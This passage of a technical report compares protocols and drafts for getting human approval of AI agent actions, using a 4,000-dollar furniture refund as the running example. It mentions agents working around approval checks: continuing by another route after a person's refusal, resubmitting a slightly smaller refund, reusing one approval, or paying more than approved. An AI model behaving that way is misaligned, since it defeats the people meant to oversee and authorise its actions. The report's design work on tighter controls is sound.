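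For the desks, the request could state: "Refund 4,000 dollars on order 8841. The warehouse shipped replacement desks yesterday, so the customer would keep both the new desks and the money. We can't recall this payment once it settles." Each sentence should link to the record behind it, and ordinary software should assemble the facts from the order and shipping systems. A confident summary that leaves out the replacements could be worse than a plain log. Hossain and colleagues' monitoring software detected 89% of the violations in a separate test, so approvers would not have seen some consequences. Facts from the supplier's records also give some protection against anyone trying to mislead the approver.

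The line about recalling the payment follows a suggestion by Salerno and colleagues, whose participants cared whether they could undo an action. The researchers also propose letting people refuse either a single action or the whole approach. One interviewee refused several requests from an agent, which then carried on by another route, and couldn't tell whether it had respected the refusals. If the finance manager can only click "reject", the agent may come back with a refund of 3,900 dollars. A "no refund on this order" button would prevent that. Both ideas are sensible, but they come from interviews and a survey, and the researchers didn't test them.

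The case for sending fewer requests rests mainly on the decline in Anthropic's experiment. Zhong and colleagues reduce requests with a file system that holds an agent's changes in a separate area until the user reviews them together at the end. During the work, it interrupts the user only for sensitive access, such as reading a password file. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before with fewer interruptions, but this doesn't show that users review the final batch well. The method also requires actions whose effects can be held until the review. The supplier could collect address changes or draft contracts for one afternoon review, but it can't send a payment provisionally and take it back later.

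The evidence for asking users to approve a plan instead of each step is weaker than the 39% rejection rate suggests. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), a study of people using agents for everyday tasks, involving users in the planning sometimes made the plans worse. Involving them in the execution clearly helped in only one task, where they could correct the agent's choice of itinerary. If users confirm only the final result, an early mistake can spoil everything after it. Salerno and colleagues report that the 48 participants in *When Should Users Check?* (2025) preferred confirmations during the task to a single one at the end, but this preference doesn't show that they caught more errors.

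A plan that listed the orders and set a maximum total would suit the batches of similar refunds that the finance manager should decide together anyway. The software would still have to check each payment against the list and send her any order that didn't match.

The supplier can also measure its own catch rate by adapting Anthropic's method. It could occasionally put a deliberately wrong refund in the manager's queue, with the payment disabled, and see whether she refuses it. She should know that such tests happen, but not when. At three requests a week, running 20 tests would take a long time and give only a rough estimate. If she caught ten of them, her true rate could be anywhere from about 27% to 73%, which is still enough to distinguish her from someone who catches 5%.

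## What do existing protocols already cover?

Even a well-worded request from the agent has to reach the finance manager, and her answer has to reach the refund tool. The agent, the refund tool, the company login and the app on her phone may come from four different vendors. They can work together only if they follow a common protocol, a published set of rules for the messages between programs. Several protocols already carry some kind of question to a person, although nobody designed them for a case like the furniture refund.

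### MCP asks whoever is using the application

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common way to connect agents to tools. A server provides the tools, such as one that issues refunds, and a client in the application that runs the agent calls them. If the server needs input from a person before it can finish, it can request that input through a feature called elicitation.

The July 2026 version changed how this works. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), servers no longer send questions to the client on their own initiative. They return the question as the result of the call. Under the rules in the Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026), the refund would go like this:

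1. The client calls the refund tool with order 8841 and 4,000 dollars.
2. The server holds the payment and returns a question, along with a block of saved state that only the server can interpret.
3. The client puts the question to the user and collects the answer.
4. The client makes the same call again and attaches the answer and the unchanged saved state.
5. The server checks both and pays.

The Agentic AI Foundation points out that no connection has to stay open while the person thinks. The server can therefore restart overnight without losing the request.

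The question can be a form or a link. A form can ask for text, numbers, a yes or no, or a choice from a list, and the user can accept, decline or cancel. "Cancel" covers closing the window without choosing, so the server can distinguish that from a refusal. These explicit responses are much better than interpreting a thumbs-up. However, form fields can have default values, and clients that support defaults should fill them in. If a developer makes "yes" the default for "approve this refund", a user who presses "submit" without reading approves the refund.

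The bigger problem is that the form goes to the user, who in the supplier's support chat is the customer. MCP doesn't specify the interface, so a developer could show the form to the finance manager instead. But the reply to the server contains only the chosen action and the form's contents. It has no field for the approver's name, so it wouldn't show that an "accept" came from her.

Forwarding a link to the manager doesn't solve this either. The Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026) requires the server to check who opens a link, and the user who starts an authorization request must also complete it. Otherwise Alice could start connecting an outside account, send the link to Bob and trick him into logging in, and the server would attach Bob's account to Alice's session. The rule guards against that attack, but it also prevents someone in finance from making the decision through a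 link from the customer's session.

MCP does better at binding an approval to a specific call. Because the saved state passes through the client, the server must assume an attacker may have altered it. The specification recommends including the caller's identity, a short expiry time and a digest (a fingerprint) of the call's important details. If the agent gets a "yes" to 4,000 dollars and then retries with 4,600, the digest no longer matches and the server rejects the call. But the server's developer chooses which details count as important, and these checks don't stop the agent from using the same "yes" twice. A server that needs single use, such as one that issues refunds, has to enforce it separately.

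The supplier can still use MCP. The Agentic AI Foundation notes that a server may return saved state without including a question. The refund server could contact the finance manager by another route and return "not yet" to each retry until she decides. That would be valid MCP, but the whole approval would happen outside the protocol. CHEQ, a proposed MCP extension, is meant to bring such confirmations into the protocol.

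### A2A passes the question back to whoever delegated the work

Agent2Agent (A2A) connects agents to other agents. Version 1.0 came out in March 2026, according to AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), an article from a project that promotes its own agent identity service. Suppose the supplier's support agent hands refunds to a separate refund agent. The refund becomes a task with an ID and a status, and two statuses pause it. "Input required" means the agent lacks information, such as which order the customer means. "Authorization required" means the agent lacks permission, and the A2A specification gives human approval before a destructive action as an example.

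The refund agent pauses the task and attaches a message explaining what it needs. The support agent, as the client, then has to resolve the request. It can ask a person, another agent or a service, and it can correct or reject the request. If it is working on a task for another agent, it can pause that task too and pass the request to that agent.

AGNTCY says this chain ultimately leads to someone who can decide. That is true in its own example, where an on-call engineer asks an agent to fix a slow checkout page and is the right person to approve a restart. It isn't true of the desks. If the customer's purchasing agent opened the complaint, the chain leads back to the customer, who wants the refund and would approve it. The supplier has to stop the request at its own boundary and send it to finance. A2A allows this but doesn't explain how to find the right person.

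A2A also doesn't define what an approval means. The current working draft, which AGNTCY quotes, leaves the scope, format, validity and revocation of an approval to the agent's developer, the issuer of the credential or an extension. Under the draft, pausing a task doesn't authorize anything, and nobody may assume that an approval given during one pause covers later messages in the same task. But two companies could both follow A2A and still disagree about whether a "yes" to $4,000 covers $4,600. A request also has no field that names the operation, so software checking the request at the boundary has to infer the operation from free text.

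The approval normally reaches the refund agent through a separate secure channel, which keeps it from the other agents in the chain. The refund agent may therefore resume and pay without notifying the support agent. Unless the support agent subscribes to updates or keeps checking, it could tell the customer that the refund is still waiting after the money has been sent.

Some products use the pause, though not necessarily to get a decision from a person. MuleSoft, which makes software for connecting business systems, uses it to obtain a missing access token. A2A's *OID4VP In-Task Authorization Extension* (2026) experimentally adds authorization during a task. AGNTCY has sketched an approval that names the task, the action and its target, but its identity service doesn't issue such approvals. The service can already hold a call and notify a person's registered device. The notification shows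 the calling agent, the agent being called and the tool requested. With only those details, it would look the same for a $40 refund as for a $4,000 one.

### OAuth permits a kind of action

OAuth is the system behind most screens that ask whether an app may access your account. The app sends you to an authorization server, where you log in and agree. The server gives the app an access token, which the app presents with each request. The token usually carries a scope, a short label such as `refunds:write`. Like Stripe's restricted key, the token shows that the software may issue refunds. It works for every refund until it expires, and it doesn't specify a particular refund or the reason for it, such as a cracked desk.

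Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, in *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, explain that a scope is good enough for reading someone's profile but can't express "transfer 45 euros to Merchant A". Their extension, which the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) has approved as a proposed standard, adds a field called `authorization_details`. For the desks it might contain:

```
{
  "type": "refund",
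  "order": "8841",
  "amount": "4000.00",
  "currency": "USD",
  "pay_to": "original payment method"
}
```

The authorization server must show these details to the person when requesting consent, and must reject any type or field it doesn't recognise. The refund service can then compare the token with the refund request, and refuse a request for 4,600 dollars if the token doesn't authorize that amount.

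When one description lists several actions and several places where they apply, the token covers every combination, which can permit more than anyone intended. Suppose the customer wants order 8841 refunded and order 8842 cancelled. If the developer lists both actions and both orders in one description, the token also permits cancelling 8841 and refunding 8842. Writing a description for each order avoids this.

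The extension also doesn't define what a refund description should look like. Each authorization server defines its own types, and software from other companies has to learn them somehow. *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (Zehavi, 2026) proposes a way for programs to look up the types instead of relying on private agreements. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the IETF and that expires after six months. The extension has no general rule for comparing two requests either, so each service has to write its own, even to determine that a refund of 3,900 dollars is smaller than one of 4,000.

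An access token also normally works more than once before it expires, so the refund service has to remember that it has already paid.

Some proposals would make approvals broader. Peng (2026), in *OAuth 2.0 Scope Aggregation for Multi-Step AI Agent Workflows*, suggests collecting all the permissions a task needs and asking for them once. The evidence on approval fatigue supports asking less often. But when the support agent starts on a complaint, nobody knows whether it will end in an apology or a 4,000-dollar refund, so a single consent at the start would have to allow both. The idea suits the order lookups and the photographs better than the payment.

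### CIBA puts the question on a named person's phone

Ordinary OAuth sends someone to a login page in their own browser, which doesn't help when the finance manager isn't part of the conversation. Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA) lets software start the process without her. Fernandez, Walter and colleagues (2021), in *OpenID Connect Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication Flow*, give the example of a bank teller who needs to confirm a customer's identity. For the refund, the steps would be:

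1. The supplier's software sends a request to the company's login provider. It has to include exactly one hint about whom to ask, such as the finance manager's email address. It can add a short message and a time limit.
2. The provider checks the software's credentials and the hint, and returns a request ID with an expiry time.
3. The provider contacts the manager's phone. She proves who she is, perhaps with a fingerprint, and approves or denies the request.
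4. The software finds out by checking repeatedly, by waiting for a notification and then collecting the result, or by having the provider deliver the result directly.
5. If she approved, the software receives an access token and an ID token, which is a signed statement of who logged in. If she refused or ran out of time, it receives a different error for each.
6. The software presents the access token to the refund service, which pays.

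This fixes most of what went wrong in the finance channel. The head of support can't answer for the manager, software doesn't have to interpret "ok, will look at this later", and silence leads to a known result. The software can also request a particular strength of login, but the provider decides.

Lodderstedt and colleagues say software can use `authorization_details` with CIBA, so the request in step 1 can include the order and the amount. Because the token represents the manager, the refund service can also check the amount against her limit. The supplier has to build that check, but CIBA gives the service a reliable name to look up.

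Vendors already sell CIBA for this purpose. Auth0's *Secure "Human in the Loop" Interactions for AI Agents* includes sample code for an agent that can trade shares only after a person approves. The article's claim that any compliant agent will work with any compliant server is too optimistic, because implementations treat CIBA's short message differently. Auth0's sample puts a whole question in the message, but Ping Identity's *PingOne Platform APIs* limits it to eight characters with no spaces. ConnectID (2026), an Australian identity scheme, requires the message and uses it to state the purpose of the request.

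These differences arise because CIBA's designers meant the message to help people match a request on one device with the prompt on another. A customer at a till sees the same code on the till and on their phone, and so knows that the two belong together. The finance manager has no till in front of her, and with only a short code on her phone she would not know what she was approving. She therefore needs the detailed description more than the customer does.

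The time limits also suit someone standing at a counter. CIBA itself sets no maximum, but PingOne's requests expire after two minutes by default and five at most, so most of a supplier's requests would expire while the manager was in a meeting. The supplier would do better to keep the refund in an ordinary task list, with the photographs, and start the CIBA request when she opens the task and presses "approve". She would then use her phone to confirm a decision she had already made, without being interrupted.

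CIBA can also generate unwanted prompts, since software that knows a user's email address may be able to send one to the user's phone. As an optional defence, the user can give the software a secret code for each request, which the software must not store. This works at a bank counter, where the user is present, but an agent working at night has nobody to ask for the code. Fernandez and colleagues suggest letting some software skip the code, such as software that has already established a secure session with the user.

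### What CIBA leaves to the supplier

A CIBA request has to name the approver, so the supplier still needs its table of roles, limits and deputies. If the manager is on leave, the provider has no rule for passing the request on. The supplier's software has to wait for the request to expire and then send a new one to her deputy.

Each request identifies one person. If company policy requires two approvals for refunds above 10,000 dollars, the software has to send two requests, and the refund service has to check that the two tokens belong to different people. A refusal doesn't include a reason or a counter-offer. If the manager thinks 2,700 dollars would be fair, the agent receives only her denial of the 4,000 dollar request. The protocol also has no standard place for evidence, although the supplier could add a link to the photographs in its own description of a refund.

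CIBA can produce useful evidence for a record. The software can sign its request, including the description of the refund, and the provider signs the ID token that names the manager. But nobody has to keep either one, and the ID token doesn't mention the refund, so an auditor would need both and something to connect them. When the provider delivers the result directly, the ID token contains the request ID, which connects them. With the other two delivery methods, the supplier has to store the connection itself.

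Even so, CIBA with `authorization_details` comes closer to meeting the supplier's needs than the other general-purpose protocols. A company whose login provider supports both could use them for refunds now. They are less useful for the advertising agency that needs a client's consent, because the client would need an account with a provider that the agency's software can use.

The drafts that might fill the remaining gaps are at an early stage. *AAP for OAuth 2.0* (IETF, 2026), another Internet-Draft, describes how to use existing OAuth mechanisms for agents and covers delegation chains and human oversight requirements. An earlier draft, *Agent-to-Agent (A2A) Profile for OAuth Transaction Tokens* (Liu and Yuan, 2025), proposed carrying the history of calls between agents inside OAuth tokens, but it has expired.

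### Payments already tie approval to amount and payee

European law solved the binding problem for online payments before businesses had AI agents. Under Delegated Regulation 2018/389, a bank has to show the payer the amount and the payee, and the code that authenticates the payment has to be specific to both. If either one changes, the code becomes invalid. The bank may accept each code only once. The regulation doesn't prescribe a method, but a bank could compute the code like this:

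code = MAC(secret key, amount, payee, one-time number)

Here MAC is a message authentication code, a short value that only someone with the secret key can compute and that changes completely if any input changes. Suppose the furniture supplier were in Europe and refunded the customer by bank transfer. The finance manager's approval would produce a code for 4,000 to the customer's account. A request for 4,600 would need a different code, as would a second payment of 4,000.

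The regulation also covers batches of payments, where the code must be specific to the total and the list of payees. This nearly fits the supplier's batch of 200 refunds of 40 dollars each, but the rule doesn't tie the code to the amount of each refund. An agent could move money from one customer's refund to another's without changing the total, unless the bank does more than the rule requires.

The rule exempts some payments, including small ones, those to payees on the payer's trusted list and those made through certain payment systems that only companies can use. The last exemption matters most here because a business agent may well pay through one of those systems. Refunds that software sends to Stripe with an API key don't go through this step either. The rule covers the payer and the bank. It doesn't specify whether the finance manager or her director should decide, and following it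 wouldn't have shown either of them that the warehouse had shipped new desks.

Agent payment protocols extend the same idea to shopping. In the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), as Google published it in September 2025, approvals are mandates, which are digitally signed statements of what the buyer has authorised. When the buyer is present, the shop signs a cart with the exact items and price, and the buyer signs it too, using a key on their own device. When the buyer is away, the agent relies on a mandate the buyer signed earlier, which sets conditions such as a maximum price and an expiry date. Another mandate shows the card network and the bank that an agent took part.

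The signed cart gives the shop and the bank the same evidence of what the buyer agreed to, which a token or a log entry at one company cannot do. The advance mandate is weaker because it is a standing rule, and it allows any purchase that meets its conditions. For example, a buyer who allows "office desks under 5,000 dollars" has also allowed badly made desks within that price limit.

AP2 covers payments from a buyer to a shop, while the furniture refund goes from the shop to the buyer. The finance manager could sign a refund mandate, but the shop and the bank would have to agree on its format and on whose signature counts. In a purchase, the person paying signs, whereas a company has to decide who may sign on its behalf.

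An approval is also easier to bind to a payment than to most other actions. Every payment has an amount and a payee, and every bank recognizes both. Contracts and emails have no pair of fields that captures what matters. Software can bind an approval to the exact text of a contract with a content hash, but changing one comma invalidates the approval, and the hash doesn't show the approver which clause to worry about.

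### Proof that a person was there

After the PocketOS deletion, Crane asked for confirmations that an agent can't complete on its own. Passkeys and hardware security keys, which many people already use to log in, can provide them through a web standard called WebAuthn. The website sends a challenge, a value that it uses only once, and can set a time limit for the response. The person touches a sensor on the device and, if the website requires it, gives a fingerprint or a PIN. The device then signs the challenge with a private key, and the signed data records whether someone was present and whether the device verified them.

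An agent controlling the manager's browser could open the approval page and press the button, but it couldn't touch the sensor. Requiring a touch is therefore a big improvement over a chat message or an emailed link. However, a touch without a PIN or fingerprint shows only that someone had the key in front of them. Many passkeys also sync between devices, so a signature doesn't always show which device the manager used.

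A WebAuthn signature covers the challenge and the address of the website, but not the words on the page. The supplier can compute the challenge from the order, the amount, the destination and a random number, which ties the signature to one refund. The manager still has to trust the page to show her that refund, because a tampered page could display 40 dollars while her device signs for 4,000. An early version of WebAuthn let the device display a text and sign it, but browsers didn't adopt this option and later versions dropped it. Secure Payment Confirmation, a newer standard for payments, has the browser itself show the payee and the amount and include both in what the device signs, but it doesn't cover contracts or database deletions.

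Proof that a person is present also doesn't show that they are paying attention. The testers who approved dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment were all present. An extra step might slow some people down, but it might also become one more thing they do without thinking.

### Coverage compared

In the table, "specified" means that the protocol or rule requires the property, "optional" means that it has a field, a setting or a recommendation for it, and "absent" means that it leaves the property to whoever builds the system. The ratings for OAuth and CIBA assume that the request includes `authorization_details`. Their binding is still rated optional because the refund service has to prevent a second use. For MCP, the verified identity belongs to the application's user. In the two payment rows, the payer counts as the right person, which doesn't settle who may act for a company. None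 of the protocols requires evidence such as photographs, so the fourth column covers only the action itself.

| Protocol or rule | Right person | Identity verified | Authority for the amount | Exact action shown | Deadline with known result | Binding to one action | Lasting record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP elicitation | Absent | Specified | Absent | Optional | Optional | Optional | Absent |
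| A2A authorization pause | Absent | Absent | Absent | Optional | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| OAuth | Absent | Specified | Absent | Specified | Absent | Optional | Absent |
| CIBA | Absent | Specified | Absent | Specified | Specified | Optional | Optional |
| AP2 signed cart | Specified | Specified | Absent | Specified | Specified | Specified | Specified |
| EU payment rule | Specified | Specified | Absent | Specified | Absent | Specified | Specified |
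| Passkey signature | Absent | Optional | Absent | Absent | Optional | Optional | Optional |

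## How would the proposed approval protocols work?

With the existing protocols, the supplier has to build an approval from parts that nobody designed to work together. Since October 2025, several small groups have drafted protocols for approving what agents do, most of them as Internet-Drafts. CHEQ mainly covers how to ask a person the right question, AADP whether the refund tool may act, and CHAP how people and agents decide together. Some shorter drafts deal with escalation, missing evidence and consent.

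### CHEQ: the refund service asks the question

*CHEQ* (Rosenberg, White and Jennings, 2025) opens with an example in which a user debates business class and coach at length with an AI travel agent, then writes "go ahead and book it". The agent misreads the conversation and books business class, which the user can't afford. A confirmation written by the same model might repeat the mistake. In CHEQ, the service that would carry out the action supplies the confirmation question, and the user's answer never passes through the model.

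For the furniture refund, the steps would be:

1. The agent calls the supplier's refund service with order 8841 and 4,000 dollars.
2. The service recognises the caller as an agent, for example by the account it uses, and finds that refunds of this size need a confirmation. It holds the refund and returns three addresses.
3. The agent keeps the address where it can later collect the result. It passes on the other two, which are the address of a confirmation server and the address of this pending refund.
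4. The person's app opens the confirmation server and hands over the address of the refund. The person logs in.
5. The confirmation server fetches the details directly from the refund service, which has signed them.
6. The person reads the details and decides. If she accepts, the confirmation server adds its own signature and sends everything back. If she refuses, it sends a rejection.
7. The refund service pays or cancels. The agent, which has been checking the result address, collects the outcome.

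The details in step 5 include the operation, the exact value of each parameter and explanations for the reader. In the draft's example, the flight number comes with the note "The overnight flight from EWR to MAD". The refund service could add that the warehouse shipped replacement desks yesterday, if it has access to the shipping records. The signatures cover the explanations as well as the values, so an auditor could later read what the manager was told about the refund, which a passkey signature doesn't allow.

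The agent carries the addresses, but it can't change $4,000 to $40 on the manager's screen or fake her approval. If it loses the addresses, no refund goes out. This protection is weaker when the person is speaking to the agent by phone, where a voice gateway reads the details aloud and posts the answer. Rosenberg and colleagues allow that gateway to run alongside the agent.

The same route can keep private data from the model. A customer could type a bank account number into the refund service's own page, and the agent would receive only confirmation that the refund had gone through. For this use, the draft lets one server do both jobs and skip the signed object. The supplier would then have to keep other evidence of what the person agreed to.

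CHEQ's biggest problem in the refund case is step 3. The draft assumes that the person confirming is the one the agent is working for, so in the support chat the addresses would go to the customer. The supplier could instead send them to the finance manager and have its own confirmation server accept only her login. CHEQ doesn't prevent this, but it has no field for an approver's role or spending limit, so the supplier would still need its table of approvers.

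The confirmation server can also belong to an outside organisation the user chooses, an option the draft calls "potentially controversial". One outside server could collect requests from all the supplier's vendors, so the manager would no longer have to watch several consoles. However, the server, not the manager, signs the acceptance, so whoever runs it could approve refunds in her name.

Rosenberg and colleagues left much of the protocol unwritten. They marked the signature details "TBD", and the sections that should define the addresses, the signed object and the messages contain only a note that details will follow. Two companies could not build compatible versions from this text. The requirements include protection against replayed confirmations, but the example object has no transaction number or expiry time. Only the separate address identifies the pending refund, so a signed object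 copied into a file doesn't show which of two similar refunds it belongs to.

The draft has no rule for what happens if the person doesn't respond. The agent keeps checking the result address, and each refund service has to set its own time limit. A refusal also leaves weaker evidence than an acceptance, because the confirmation server sends it without a signed object.

### AADP: permission for one action at one moment

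CHEQ assumes that the refund service already has rules about which calls need a person's approval. *The Agent Action Decision Protocol (AADP)* (Saha, 2026) specifies how software should apply such rules. An enforcement point sits wherever an action happens, such as in front of the refund tool, and may not act without a permit. A decision point holds the company's rules, budgets and approvals, and answers each request. Several enforcement points share one decision point, so the supplier's refund tool and its purchasing tool could draw on the same daily budget.

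The company assigns each type of action to one of four tiers:

| Tier | Name | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | observe | Read data |
| 1 | auto | Act alone, if the action is reversible |
| 2 | auto_capped | Act alone within budgets |
| 3 | confirm | Act only after a person approves |

The decision point can move a particular request to a stricter tier, and it has to give the reason. In Saha's worked example, payments normally belong to tier 2, but a transfer of 4,000 euros moves up to tier 3. Apart from the currency, this could be the furniture refund:

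1. The enforcement point asks for permission to pay, under request ID A.
2. The decision point answers "propose", which means that a person must approve first. It creates an approval record with a deadline and returns the record's ID.
3. The finance manager approves.
4. The enforcement point asks again, under a new request ID B, and cites the approval.
5. The decision point checks the request again and returns a permit with a deadline of its own.
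6. The enforcement point pays.
7. It reports the result, and the decision point records it.

The second request needs a new ID because the decision point always returns the original answer when an ID is repeated. If the enforcement point reused A, it would get "propose" again.

An approval starts as pending and becomes approved, denied or expired. If two managers click at the same moment, the decision point has to accept one click and reject the other. It also has to reject any click after the deadline and record who approved and when. The approval works for one resumed request, so the agent can't use it for a second refund.

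If the agent requests 4,600 dollars instead of the approved 4,000, the decision point should treat the request as unapproved. AADP requires the new request to be "equivalent" to the approved one but doesn't define the word. Most people would agree that 4,600 is not equivalent to 4,000, but they might disagree about 3,900, or about the same amount sent to a different account belonging to the same customer. Two products that both follow AADP could therefore treat the same request differently.

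The decision point must also check a request against fixed limits before sending it to anyone for approval. A mistaken refund of $4 million would therefore never reach the manager.

### What the second check catches

The check in step 5 is AADP's main improvement over frameworks that run whatever a person confirmed. The refund doesn't go out if someone at the supplier has activated the emergency stop since the manager approved it, or if other payments have used up the daily budget.

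AADP would not automatically have caught the outdated transfer in Agno, where another payment reduced the balance below a required reserve. The decision point rechecks the state it holds, such as budgets and approvals. It would detect the shortfall only if the supplier had made the account balance part of its rules.

Under a literal reading of the draft, a failed second check also uses up the manager's approval. Suppose she approves the refund at four in the afternoon, but the daily budget is exhausted when the agent returns at five. The decision point denies the request and marks the approval as used. The budget is available the next morning, but she has to approve the same refund again. This errs on the side of safety but creates extra requests.

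### Why AADP can't guarantee exactly one refund

A lost reply causes the same uncertainty for AADP as for EffectMatch. If the enforcement point crashes after sending the refund but before saving the reply, it is left with a permit and no result, which fits two different histories:

| What happened before the crash | If the tool tries again | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| The payments company never got the request | The customer gets $4,000 | The customer gets nothing |
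| The payments company paid | The customer gets $8,000 | The customer gets $4,000 |

AADP's records are the same in both rows, so a rule based only on them can't be right in both. Saha therefore promises only that each permit allows one attempt and each request gets one recorded decision. The payment itself happens outside the protocol.

After such a crash, the enforcement point may try again only if it can establish that the customer was not paid. Otherwise it has to report "timeout" and leave someone at the supplier to determine whether the customer was paid. AADP also recommends an idempotency key computed from the permit, but the guarantee against paying twice then comes from the payments company.

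The same crash reveals a gap in the budget rules. The decision point sets aside 4,000 dollars of the daily budget when it issues the permit. If no report arrives by the permit's deadline, it has to release the money, because otherwise an agent could block everyone else's payments by collecting permits and never using them. Saha describes the money in this situation as budget "that no action ever spent", but in the second row of the table it has been spent. The budget would show 4,000 dollars more than is left, and the agent could go over the daily limit without breaking any rule.

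### Irreversible actions in AADP

According to its abstract, AADP includes "the rule that an irreversible action is never executed autonomously", but the numbered rule in the body is narrower. Under that rule, a tier 1 action without a registered means of reversal goes to a person. The rule doesn't mention tier 2, where actions run without approval as long as they stay within budget.

This is convenient for refunds, because the supplier wants its agent to pay 400 dollars without asking, even though the supplier may never get the money back. But the same wording would let an agent delete a database or email an admission of fault if someone had placed those actions in tier 2. A company that wants the rule stated in the abstract has to put every irreversible action in tier 3 itself.

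The decision point also can't verify that a reversal works, only that somebody has registered one. Saha advises companies not to call an action reversible if undoing it depends on a party they don't control, so a refund that the customer would have to send back doesn't count.

### What AADP leaves to the company

AADP deliberately doesn't cover who is notified about a pending approval, or how. The supplier would have to connect the decision point to an approval page, a phone prompt or a CHEQ confirmation, and choose which facts to show there. Each request includes the agent's own explanation. The decision point may not base its verdict on that explanation, but an approval page could still show it to the manager.

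The standard web version of AADP has at least two roles, one that can ask for decisions and report results, and another that can approve and deny. This keeps an agent from approving its own refund. But the approving role can also replace the company's rules and operate the emergency stop, which is more power than a finance manager needs. The supplier can create a narrower role, but AADP doesn't define one, and it has no field for the largest amount the manager may approve.

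The protocol also relies on the enforcement points to do only what was approved. An enforcement point that requests permission to pay 40 dollars and then pays 4,000 defeats the protocol completely. In the current version, permits are unsigned, and by default anyone who obtains one can use it. Saha plans a signed permit tied to the exact action. Until then, AADP suits a single company that runs all the parts itself, and it can't carry an approval from the supplier to an outside payments company.

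### CHAP: approval as part of shared work

The finance manager may want to do more than say yes or no. If two of the six desks are usable, she may want to refund only 2,700 dollars, or she may think somebody else should decide. CHAP, the draft by Shahid and colleagues that uses the example of a support credit crossing two thresholds, has message types for both.

People, agents and other software join a workspace. A program called the coordinator checks each message against the workspace's rules and adds the ones it accepts to an append-only log, where later entries can correct earlier ones but never replace them. The core of the protocol covers only tasks, participants, results and this log. Eleven optional modules cover everything else, including reviews, so a company that installed only the core would not get approvals.

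Shahid and colleagues include an invented log of a refund for a damaged order. Adapted to the desks, it would go roughly like this:

1. A support employee assigns the complaint to the agent.
2. The agent asks the employee whether the customer wants a refund or a replacement, and the employee answers.
3. The agent submits a draft refund of 4,000 dollars and cites the lookups behind it.
4. The coordinator asks the finance manager for a review.
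5. She changes the amount to 2,700 dollars and gives her reason.
6. If the new amount is still above her limit, the coordinator opens a vote among a group of authorised people.
7. Once the refund has enough votes, the coordinator assigns the payment to a second agent, which returns the transaction number.

Step 5 is an override. Its record contains the draft's fingerprint, the exact changes, the final version and the manager's reason. It can also show whether she kept the agent's decision and improved the wording, or replaced it with her own. After a few months the supplier could see whether its agent mostly proposes wrong amounts or writes cold letters. These problems need different fixes, and a plain "reject" wouldn't distinguish them.

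The manager can also abstain or escalate. At the end of a shift she can hand her open tasks to a colleague with a note on each, and the coordinator reassigns them only when the colleague accepts. For group decisions, the supplier can require one yes, a majority or everyone's agreement, or give some members more weight or a veto. Such a rule would have settled the conflicting replies in the finance channel.

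CHAP records the decision, but it does not control the payment. The second agent pays through an ordinary tool, outside the workspace, and cites the tool call afterwards. If that agent pays 4,000 dollars instead of 2,700, an auditor may find the difference in the log, but CHAP would not have stopped the payment. The CHAP paper acknowledges that the protocol doesn't secure outside tools by itself. The supplier would also need an enforcement point like AADP's in front of the payment tool.

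The supplier also has to write its own rules for which drafts get a review, and the paper's example is a poor one to copy. It sends high-risk tasks to full review and sorts the rest by the agent's reported confidence. Those at 85% or above can skip review or get only occasional checks. The paper also includes a sample message that assigns an agent to answer a customer who wants a refund for a broken order, and labels the task "medium". Under the example rule, a confident agent could finish that task without a review, however large the refund. Shahid and colleagues present the rule as an illustration and leave the thresholds to each company.

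CHAP's default answers apply only to short questions like the one in step 2. The paper describes no default answer for a full review, so the supplier has to decide what happens when the finance manager is on leave.

### HEM: a list of people to ask

*The Human Escalation Mechanism (HEM) for Agentic AI Systems* (Sato, 2026) covers that case. When an agent needs a decision, the software governing the agent freezes its session and sends a request to the first person on an ordered list. If the request can't be delivered, the software immediately moves to the next person. If the finance manager receives it but doesn't answer in time, the next person must get a notification within 30 seconds.

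If nobody on the list answers, the work stays suspended unless the company has chosen to end the session. HEM also has a setting that treats silence as approval, but a company can't use it for high-value actions or for actions that a rule has sent to a person, so it would never release the $4,000 refund.

The manager can approve the refund, approve it with conditions, substitute a different action, grant the agent more budget or end the session. She can also ask for more time, but only once. An approval doesn't override the company's rules, so the software still refuses a refund that the rules forbid. Sato describes these six types of answer but also requires the software to accept only five, so two developers could reasonably interpret the protocol differently.

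Freezing the session delays unrelated changes. While the agent waits, it can read data and plan but can't change anything. If the same session also covers a wrong delivery address, the agent can't correct it until finance has decided about the refund.

Unlike CHEQ, HEM requires the manager to sign her answer with her own key. Her signature covers the request ID, her own ID, the type of decision and the time, but not the conditions she sets. If she approves a refund on the condition that it is at most $2,700, someone who can alter the message in transit could change the limit to $4,000 and the signature would still be valid. Including the conditions in the signed data would fix this.

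In CHEQ, the refund service triggers the confirmation and the agent can't skip it, so Sato is wrong to contrast it with HEM as a confirmation that the agent chooses to request. The ordered list and the rules for silence are better reasons to prefer HEM. The two could also work together, since HEM doesn't prescribe how requests are delivered and lists CHEQ as one option.

### Drafts on missing evidence and consent

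An agent that requests a refund without the necessary approval usually gets an error message with no instructions. *An Authorization Evidence Challenge for High-Risk Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026) proposes a reply that software can act on. The refund service lists the evidence it still needs, such as a signed approval no more than five minutes old. It also sends a one-time number and a digest of the refund, which it computes from its own description of the action and never copies from the agent. The agent obtains the approval, perhaps through CHEQ, and tries again. If something is still missing, the next reply lists only that.

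This design makes it hard to get approval for one refund and use it for another. It doesn't cover choosing or contacting the approver. If the manager approves at 10:05 and the agent checks for answers every hour on the hour, her approval will be 55 minutes old when the agent presents it. That exceeds the age limit, so the service will require a new one. To avoid this, the supplier would have to allow older approvals or make the agent collect them promptly.

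*Agent Operation Authorization* (Liu, Zhu and Krishnan, 2026) focuses on proving what a user agreed to. The agent sends a proposed rule to an authorization server, which shows the user a description and asks for consent. When the user clicks, the server signs a record of the displayed text, the click and the time, and puts it in the access token that the agent then uses. This record is better evidence of what the user read than CIBA's signed statement, which shows only who logged in.

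But the text on the screen can differ from the rule that the software enforces. In the draft's example, the user agrees to "Add items under $50 to cart" during a sale. The proposed rule allows any transaction up to and including $50, and it doesn't mention a cart. The token lasts about thirteen and a half hours and the rule sets no limit on the total, so an agent could make repeated purchases of $50 each in that time. Saha also points out that the draft doesn't limit cumulative spending.

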